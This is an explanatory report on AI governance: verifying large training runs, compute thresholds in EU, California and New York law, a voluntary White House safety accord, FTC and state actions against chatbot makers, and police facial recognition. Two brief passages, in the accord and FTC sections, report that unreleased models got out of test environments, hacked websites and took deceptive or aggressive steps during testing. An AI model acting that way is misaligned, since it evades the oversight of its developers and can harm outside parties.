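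Scher and Thiergart think that most of the verification methods they examined need years of research. But inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, and Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often make up for missing technology. Checking a large training run to a useful degree is therefore technically possible, but getting rivals to allow the inspections is harder.

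### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, doubts that better technology will settle this. Daley imagines a modest agreement between the United States and China. Each government would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop training. The agreement would aim to reduce the risk of a sudden surprise.

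Even to confirm just the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do secret government work and how a leading company organises its training.

Daley takes the disclosure problem from Coe and Vaynman's work on why arms control is so rare, and adds that better monitoring can make it worse. Software that can detect a hidden run in a site's records may also reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable the country's computing is. A rival could keep the records and analyse them again in five years with better software. Governments that expect this will provide less data, which leaves more doubt about whether they are cheating. Opponents of the agreement can then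 use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

The negotiations over nuclear testing in 1963 went wrong in a similar way. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union offered three. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not scientific ones. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

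Baker and colleagues are more optimistic that inspections can protect secrets. Inspectors could run their tests on a sealed computer that outputs only "pass" or "fail", and the inspected country could check that no other information leaves the room. They also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Daley wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from other information in this way, but he considers it unproven that they could do so against a hostile state.

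Daley's argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about a kind of agreement that nobody has tried to negotiate. Better monitoring could help or hurt, depending on whether it reduces doubt faster than it reveals secrets, and nobody has measured either for a real data centre. After 1963, scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear tests, which later became part of the comprehensive test ban treaty. This technical work eventually narrowed the disagreement, but AI is changing much faster than nuclear testing did.

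Monitoring of any kind also has a limit. Daley argues that if one side believes a lead in AI would give it lasting dominance, it has no reason to warn its rival about its progress. This argument is much weaker inside a country, where regulators can compel companies to answer.

### Compute thresholds in law

Domestic regulators have moved first. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to identify which developers to regulate.

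| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Other conditions | Regulators can also designate smaller models | Heaviest duties only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
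| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers in August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

These laws let a developer train a model with any amount of compute, as long as it does the required testing and reporting. That keeps the cost to companies small, which is one reason the laws exist. The European fines are large enough to matter, but even the largest fine in New York is trivial for a company that spends $10 billion a quarter on computing.

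The American laws could also be short-lived. The White House has proposed a federal law that would override state rules on AI, though it had not been enacted as of July 2026 (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*). Congress has already tried and failed to override them, and by late September it was at an impasse over AI legislation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

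A compute threshold is hard for outsiders to check because many developers no longer publish enough information to calculate their training compute. Epoch AI often has to estimate it from a model's test scores, and when it tried this on models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It placed 33 models above the European threshold and found another 22 that it thought were below but could not be sure about. Regulators will mostly have to rely on what developers tell them, at least until some of Baker's technical methods are available.

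### Why a fixed threshold weakens

A threshold is useful only if training compute helps predict what a model can do, and that relationship keeps changing. DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched the leading American models of its time, although its training used only a third as much compute as the European threshold and a thirtieth as much as the American ones.

Better algorithms and data let developers get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about an eighth as much in two years, and a developer could then build it while staying well below the threshold in California or New York.

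Regulators have reasons both to raise and to lower a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is a reason to raise the threshold so that it still covers only the frontier. But training is also becoming more efficient, which is a reason to lower it so that it still covers models with dangerous abilities. Baker and colleagues accept that no rule could hold back a particular ability forever. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the newest models, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap.

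Developers have also found ways to improve models without a larger training run. A "reasoning" model works through a problem in many steps before it answers, and it can often do better with more computing time. Daley notes that this can produce new abilities with no new training for a monitor to detect. The thresholds in the three laws count only training compute.

OpenAI used less compute for the first stage of training GPT-5, released in 2025, than the trend in its earlier models implied. Each earlier version had used about 100 times as much for this stage as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between serving users and research in 2025, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of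 final training runs. A limit on the final run would leave much of this activity untouched, including work on models that a company keeps for internal use.

Compute is still a useful measure despite these problems, because a large run is one of the few warnings regulators can get before a powerful model exists and can be tested. But the threshold needs regular revision, and a treaty is much harder to revise than a regulation. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, whereas two rival governments would have to negotiate every change, and each would know which threshold suited its own companies.

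### What developers and governments would lose

Anthropic's finances give an idea of the money involved. In November 2026, the company raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported. Earlier that month, it disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so the company can meet them only if it keeps growing very quickly.

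Under a cap on training, these data centres could still run existing models for customers, and a company that trained less would save money on research. But customers pay most for the best models, and if progress stopped, cheaper competitors could catch up, including makers of open-weight models, whose models are only months behind. Investors who bought shares expecting rapid growth would lose a great deal.

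A company that stopped training on its own would lose much more than one whose competitors also had to stop. This may explain why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been the most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, as Duball notes, while his company continues to buy computing power rapidly. The stakes for developers therefore depend on how many competitors the same rule would bind.

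The same reasoning applies to governments, with the added problem that the United States would lose more of its advantage than China under the same limit, because American companies have far more chips. China might therefore welcome such a limit, though it also fears falling behind. Baker and colleagues describe how lawmakers in both countries retreated from stricter proposals because of the rivalry. In February 2026, the American delegation to a summit in India publicly rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

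Developers and their investors have also spent heavily on politics. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future, a campaign group opposed to strict AI regulation, was starting with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

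The larger group did not get the result it wanted from its spending. After the November 2026 midterm elections, the news site Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favouring safety rules had done well. It considered strong federal legislation much more likely than before, although President Trump would still have to sign it. High stakes have given the companies a reason to resist regulation, but they have also led voters and politicians to care about AI.

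### What the companies have agreed to

The main American agreement on frontier models is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI). The signatories include all five developers in Epoch AI's count and the leading chip designer, Nvidia. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, did not sign.

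Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four kinds of oversight that the companies promised. They will monitor their models' capabilities and behavior during and after training. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor will assess it, and a board committee will receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to prevent their models from hacking into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

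The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to set up their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They promised minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aimed to hold the first board reviews by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

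The accord also sets out no penalties for companies that break their promises, though they might suffer bad publicity, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. It places no limit on the size of a training run, and the companies choose and pay their own auditors. It could still be useful if the auditors get real access, because regulators would have some experience to draw on when they write binding rules. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

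An earlier federal measure, an order Trump signed in June 2026, encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order is also voluntary, and in September the government still had not published the framework for the reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. Without it, outsiders can't tell what the government looks for or whether a poor result would delay a release.

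Some critics are asking a court for a much stronger limit, a block on further development of the most advanced models. On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

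The plaintiffs have a difficult case because they are asking a court to use a general business law to stop an entire line of research that legislators have chosen to permit. If they won, however, the order would cover all five leading American developers, and a company that ignored it could be punished for contempt of court. The order would not apply to developers in China, as the defendants will probably point out.

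## What can rules reach once a model is in public use?

American regulators have acted far more often against AI products than against training runs. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and eight states sued OpenAI on a single day. The chatbot company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that month while dozens of states pressed it for safety changes. All three companies run models on servers they control, which gives regulators options they don't have when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

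### Hosted models

A regulator who wants to change how popular chatbots behave has fairly few companies to contact. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general sent AI companies a letter warning them about chatbots that had held sexual conversations with children. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states* lists 12 recipients, but one of them, Replika, is a product of another, Luka. The market is also concentrated. The states suing OpenAI say ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

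Hosted providers can keep detailed records, which regulators can demand. Character.AI stores every exchange between its users and its chatbots, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. By March 2025, the company had recorded more than 21.6 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million with a declared age under 18, according to a Kentucky complaint that the states cited in a later court notice (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Such records let officials find out who used a product, what it told them and what the company knew.

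A provider can also change a hosted product for everyone at once. It can add a filter, close a feature to children or switch the service off in one country. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. In 2025, American attorneys general asked AI companies to adopt safety testing, clear warnings and recall procedures, according to the Connecticut Attorney General. A hosted model is easier to recall than a car because the company already has every copy.

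### Open-weight models

A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores that week. The order did not affect anyone already running a DeepSeek model on their own machine, because those copies send the company no data.

Running one copy of a model takes little hardware. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights occupy about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so they fit on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory. A small model with 8 billion weights occupies 4 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight, and can run on a good laptop.

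The verification system that Baker and colleagues propose leaves out small-scale computing, so international inspectors would miss both the server and the laptop. They could still check a rule on mass deployment, such as a requirement to test, before millions of people can use a model, whether it would help people build weapons of mass destruction. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) recommend a similar exclusion for controls on computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and think that dangerous small-scale uses will probably need other approaches.

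Open weights make it easier for a regulator to examine and test a model, because anyone can download the file and repeat a test as often as they like without the file changing. But the regulator can't see who else has a copy, what they use it for or how they have altered it.

Regulators can require a developer to test a model before publishing it, but that chance comes only once, and models trained with less compute, such as DeepSeek-V3, can fall outside such rules. They can ask the websites that distribute a model to remove it, but people who already have copies can share them elsewhere. They can also take action against a business that builds a product on downloaded weights. A company that offers a companion chatbot to the public is a hosted provider whether it trained the model or downloaded it, and its customers can complain or sue in either case.

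The hardest case is a person who runs an altered model privately. Prevention has to happen before the model is released, because afterwards the authorities probably won't learn about such use unless the person does visible harm. They will then have to investigate that harm as they would any other offence.

### Why products are easier to check than training

Officials can often check a chatbot by opening an account, whereas checking a training run requires access to a data centre or the developer's records. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board brought an action alleging that a Character.AI character had presented itself as a licensed doctor, which an official could find out by chatting with it. Outside groups can test products too. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, rated Character.AI an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers, according to the states' notice.

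Users also produce evidence. A family that believes a chatbot harmed their child may have the conversations on the child's phone, and if they sue, the court can order the company to hand over more records. During a training run, there are no customers to notice if the developer skips a safety test.

Tests are much worse at finding rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. A tester who holds 10,000 ordinary conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it, and would need about 3 million conversations for a 95 percent chance. But OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and if each had only one conversation a week, the same failure would occur about 1,200 times a week. Testers who know what to look for will do better, but a provider that searches its own logs is still much more likely than an outsider to find such failures.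 This is a good reason for regulators to demand access to the records as well as the product.

Logs also have gaps. A company may have a complete record of what its users said and still not know how old they are, because the birthdates they declare may be false. The states argue that Character.AI probably classified data from many children as adult data between 2022 and 2025.

A provider can also change a hosted product overnight, for example by replacing the underlying model or loosening its filters, and earlier test results then no longer describe the product in use. Regulators can test repeatedly or require companies to report changes, but both take more staff than a single inspection.

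Public tests miss private deployments. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers may never let an outsider try it, and a developer may use its best model internally for months before releasing it. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that several unreleased models hacked websites or took deceptive or aggressive steps during testing in 2026. The public could not examine these models and depended on what the developers disclosed.

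### The FTC's investigation

These incidents helped bring the FTC into AI safety. The agency opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation became public on September 30, when Walker (2026) reported it in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*.

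On October 14 the FTC sent each company a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages. According to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, it asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Curi also reports that Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

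Marketing matters here because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can therefore compare a company's public claims about safety with the company's internal incident reports, without needing a new AI law or a technical definition of a dangerous model. But this authority doesn't set a general standard for how safe a model must be. A company that promises little is harder to accuse of deception, although the FTC could still argue that its conduct was unfair.

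Subpoenas gather evidence before a possible lawsuit and don't establish that either company broke the law. The FTC's completed AI cases include much smaller ones. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. It had accused them of deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". It is still unknown whether the same approach can change the behaviour of a leading general-purpose model.

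In October, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force co-chaired by FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix the cause. If companies comply, regulators will learn about some failures that no public test could find. However, regulators will still depend on companies to recognise incidents and decide to report them.

### Character.AI

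States have used similar consumer protection powers against Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, often for weeks or months. In 2024 a wrongful-death lawsuit alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn a 14-year-old boy into a dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Several states then began investigations, including one the Texas Attorney General announced into Character.AI and 14 other companies under state children's safety and privacy laws. More families sued over deaths and self-harm, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes.

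In 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. According to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, it described its measures as more conservative than its peers' in many respects. The states objected that the limit applied only to users the company had correctly identified as minors, that users could get around it and that it left out a feature called Stories. The limit was also voluntary, so the company or a future owner could reverse it.

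Kentucky sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026, becoming the first state to bring a case over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state is seeking a permanent court order against the company, civil penalties and the surrender of profits (Bloomberg Government, *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*). The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint also names the company's two founders, which could matter if the company can't pay.

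Other states tried to negotiate safety terms, but had reached no agreement when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Its court papers list high costs first, "coupled with" possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, concludes from the documents that the business was rapidly using up its cash. Lawsuits and regulators probably weakened an already weak business, but nobody can say whether it would have survived without them.

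The bankruptcy gave the states a new opportunity, because a court had to approve any sale. On October 14 they listed their conditions for a buyer, including age checks that rely on more than a declared birthdate, the removal of characters posing as doctors, therapists or lawyers, and a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale. A draft sale contract left out all nine of the states' conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The states and a Justice Department official also wanted an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. On October 30 the judge declined to require one but encouraged the company to consider it (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026).

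By late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia were opposing the auction of Character.AI users' data. The sale would have included the chats of 2.1 million minors, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The states' and District's attorneys general accused the company of breaking a promise to its users, while the company argued that its privacy policy allowed the transfer.

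The company announced the outcome on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, bid more than $32 million for the platform, including its AI models, and plans to keep it running. Adults' chat histories will move to the new owner, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. The announcement gives no reason for this exclusion, though it matches part of what the states had asked for. The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

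The dispute also shows a drawback of relying on hosted providers to monitor their users. The logs that help an investigator can contain a teenager's account of a mental illness, and they can be sold if the provider goes bankrupt. A rule that makes companies keep more records for safety therefore needs to limit who else can get them.

### Which changes did regulators force?

Several governments have moved from lawsuits to specific rules for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is not human if they might think otherwise, to remind users they know are minors of this at least every three hours, and to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. New York has had a similar law since November 2025, and Connecticut has passed SB 5. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint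 and New EU Rules* that the California law lets people who suffer harm sue without waiting for a regulator. Enforcement therefore depends less on the attorney general's budget or politics.

Europe has relied on privacy law. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, partly over inadequate age verification. AI companion companies have also settled five wrongful-death cases, according to Mills. The fine penalizes past conduct, and the settlements don't by themselves show that any product became safer.

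The changes below have different causes, and some are easier to attribute to regulators than others.

| Change | Date | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds privacy notices and an age check to ChatGPT in Italy | April 2023 | A regulator's order |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for users under 18 | 2025 | The company's decision, during lawsuits and state investigations |
| OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls | August 2026 | The company's decision, after private lawsuits and one by Florida |
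| Meta agrees to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram | August 2026 | A settlement with nearly every state |
| Character.AI's buyer agrees to a sale without under-18 accounts | December 2026 | A term of the sale, after the states objected |

Only the Italian change clearly followed a direct order. The Meta settlement, which concerns social media and not chatbots, is also binding but came out of litigation. Timing is the only evidence that outside pressure led to the two voluntary changes. Both companies were facing lawsuits and bad publicity, but either might also have acted for commercial reasons. The distinction is useful mainly because a company that breaks an order or a settlement can end up back in court, while one that drops a voluntary safeguard may face only criticism.

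In the United States, attorneys general regulate partly by suing, so the line between regulation and litigation is often unclear. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026. Eight other states filed separate cases on October 14 under general consumer protection laws, most of which long predate chatbots. The eight states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responds that it has built protections for teenagers and will keep improving them. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), while the coalition against Character.AI included members of both parties.

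A lawsuit about a product can also extend to training. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without safeguards from a third party. If the court granted the second request, a case about what a chatbot said to teenagers would also restrict the development of unreleased models.

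### Does popularity protect a product?

A government that restricts a product with more than a billion users will annoy many of them, including voters who use it for work or school. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion article, describes a similar problem from 1978, when the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked the agency as a "great national nanny", and Congress reduced its powers. Restricting a chatbot could provoke a stronger reaction, because a chatbot that someone talks to every day is much more personal than food advertising.

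OpenAI would also fight a complete ban on ChatGPT much harder than a rule on break reminders, because a ban would threaten most of its revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026.

But most product rules leave the product on sale. Even Florida's request would let adults keep using ChatGPT. Meta's settlement could cost it about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). It also requires numerous changes to Facebook and Instagram, but both services continue. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar safety measures. OpenAI also says it wants rules that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". Companies have an interest in this, since they lose fewer users over an unpopular safeguard if competitors must adopt it too.

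The two views are compatible if they apply to different rules. Taking a popular chatbot away from everyone is much harder politically than requiring safeguards for children or honest claims about safety. Popularity may even help with such requirements, because a larger audience means more people who could be harmed, more worried parents and more political credit for an attorney general who acts. The evidence that companies will accept these rules is mixed. Meta settled only after a trial had begun, and OpenAI is still contesting the claims against it.

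Restricting one group of users can also be expensive for some companies. About 10 percent of Character.AI's American accounts had a declared age under 18, and the true share was probably higher. A company whose general-purpose assistant has many paying business customers can more easily afford to restrict teenagers than one whose entertainment app depends on long conversations with young people.

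The number of users alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a developer has to lose. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, yet the winning bid for its platform was only about $1.60 per user. OpenAI has far more to lose, and the courts could take more of it than most AI laws would. A bill the size of Meta's would equal more than a third of OpenAI's annual revenue, far more than any fine under New York's law on frontier models. A developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing from most of their users, so neither a court nor a regulator could threaten it with losing them as customers.

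## Why are some AI applications restricted while others spread?

Most rules about chatbots leave the product on sale because a chatbot has many uses. Facial recognition software does little except match faces, so a ban on matching faces bans the whole product. In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to stop its police from using facial recognition. But by late 2026 the British government was paying to triple the number of police vans that use it to scan crowds.

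Hardly anyone publicly defends apps that undress people in photographs, which helps explain why the European Union has banned them. AI-made election advertisements are harder to restrict because the politicians who would have to pass the rules also use them.

### How a face becomes a template

Facial recognition software estimates how similar two faces are. It finds the face in each image and uses a neural network to convert it into a template, usually a list of a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.

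The software then calculates a similarity score for two templates and reports a possible match if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Some live police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the software to miss more of the people the police want to find.

| Use | What the software compares | Example |
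|---|---|---|
| Confirming an identity | One face with one stored template | A phone checks that its owner is holding it |
| Live search | Every passer-by with a watchlist | Cameras on a van look for wanted people |
| Retrospective search | One image with a large database | A detective looks for a suspect filmed by a shop |
| Officer-initiated search | One person in front of an officer with a list | An officer photographs someone who will not give a name |

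Confirming an identity is the easiest task, because the software makes one comparison and the person usually cooperates. A live search compares each passer-by with thousands of faces, and most passers-by are not suspected of anything. A retrospective search typically lists the most similar faces in the database, which can look convincing even if the suspect is not in the database. An officer then has to judge whether any of them is the suspect.

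British police use retrospective facial recognition more widely than live facial recognition. POST counts 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024. Police commonly search the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records. Live cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024.

### Four false alerts in a million

London's Metropolitan Police, the largest user of facial recognition in the UK, reports a very low error rate. Its live cameras scanned more than three million faces in 2025 and produced 12 false alerts, or about four per million faces, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

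At this rate, a citywide network that scanned five million faces a day would produce about 20 false alerts a day, or 7,300 a year.

The share of alerts that are false also depends on how many wanted people walk past. In the year to September 2025, the Met's cameras produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, so fewer than 1 percent were false. There were roughly 690 correct alerts per million faces. If the same cameras stood where they could recognise only one wanted person per million faces, 80 percent of the alerts would be false.

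The British Transport Police tried live facial recognition at London railway stations. By June 2026 the force had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with no correct alerts and one false one, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology. By September the total had passed 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with still only one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). At the Metropolitan Police's error rate, 500,000 faces would produce two false alerts, so the software was probably no less accurate in the stations, even though it found nobody the police wanted.

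A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts. If the Met's list held 10,000 faces, four false alerts per million passers-by would mean one error in about 2.5 billion comparisons. At that rate, comparing the crowd with all 16.5 million records in the national database would produce about 6,600 false alerts per million people, or almost 20,000 for three million. The police could raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, but they would then miss more wanted people. Limiting who can go on a watchlist therefore protects accuracy as well as privacy.

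Small trials can't establish an error rate as low as the Met's. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, tested live facial recognition on about 7,500 faces at the port of Holyhead in November 2025. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that the target was a false alert rate of 0.1 percent and that there were no incorrect alerts. But a trial of this size could easily produce no false alerts even if the true rate were 50 times the Met's. The target was also lax, since it would allow 3,000 false alerts in a crowd of three million.

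It is also unclear from the Met's figures whether false alerts fall evenly on different groups. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's 2025 report involved Black people. The Met responded that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But even if 40 percent of the passers-by were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1 percent of the time. The software might not be the cause, because a watchlist with many Black people on it would also produce more false matches for Black passers-by. The Met points to independent tests that found its live system balanced at the thresholds it uses.

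The evidence of bias is stronger for retrospective searches. POST describes 2025 tests in which a common algorithm produced more false positives for Black and Asian faces, and it links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. The Home Office plans to offer police forces a new algorithm, which it describes as free of bias, in 2027.

None of the Met's 12 false alerts led to an arrest, but a false alert can still be unpleasant. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after the software matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. The officers doubted the match but still made him prove his identity. They threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints, according to Holgate and Farbey's (2026) judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

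### Who would have to comply?

A rule on sales of face-matching software would at first have to bind only a few companies. British police forces buy most of their face-matching software from private suppliers, including NEC, Cognitec and Idemia. But a force could replace a supplier that withdrew, because the US standards institute NIST has tested algorithms from hundreds of developers, and free versions are available online.

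A rule on the use of facial recognition has to bind many organisations. England and Wales have 43 regional police forces, and the United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies. Shops can use the technology too. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid ran it in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters, and the software falsely flagged customers thousands of times. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission that banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

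Outsiders can check only part of how the police use facial recognition. Anyone can see a van with cameras on its roof, but not whether its software is matching faces or who is on the watchlist. A retrospective search is even harder to notice, because a detective runs it at a desk on images that ordinary cameras have already recorded. In 2024 it emerged that British forces had searched the passport database, which holds images of more than 45 million people. An auditor who can read the search logs can check much more than a member of the public can.

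The largest technology companies had little to lose from restrictions on face recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that a sheriff's office in Oregon paid Amazon about $7 a month for its face searches. Facebook shut down its system for recognising people in photographs in 2021 and deleted more than a billion face templates, while its advertising business carried on as before. Specialist suppliers have much more to lose because face matching is a large part of what they sell.

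The police are the strongest defenders of live facial recognition. The Met has credited it with more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, and its commissioner, Mark Rowley, has urged Parliament not to "over-regulate" such tools. In Home Office research from 2025, 64 percent of the public supported police use of facial recognition and 11 percent opposed it.

Not everyone on a watchlist is a fugitive. The Met's 2,067 correct alerts in the year to September 2025 led to 962 arrests, fewer than half. Police also use the cameras to check on people under court restrictions. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival in London, they stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions.

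Confirming a person's identity is easy to distinguish from searching a crowd. The line between live and retrospective searches is less clear, because a police force could record a crowd and search the footage a few minutes later. The EU's AI Act therefore counts a search after a short delay as live, but someone still has to decide how long a short delay can be.

### American bans and withdrawals

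After San Francisco, about 20 other American local governments, including Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon, restricted police use of facial recognition. Portland also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

Three large companies withdrew from the police market in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its software, which it later extended indefinitely, and Microsoft promised not to sell to American police until a national law was in place.

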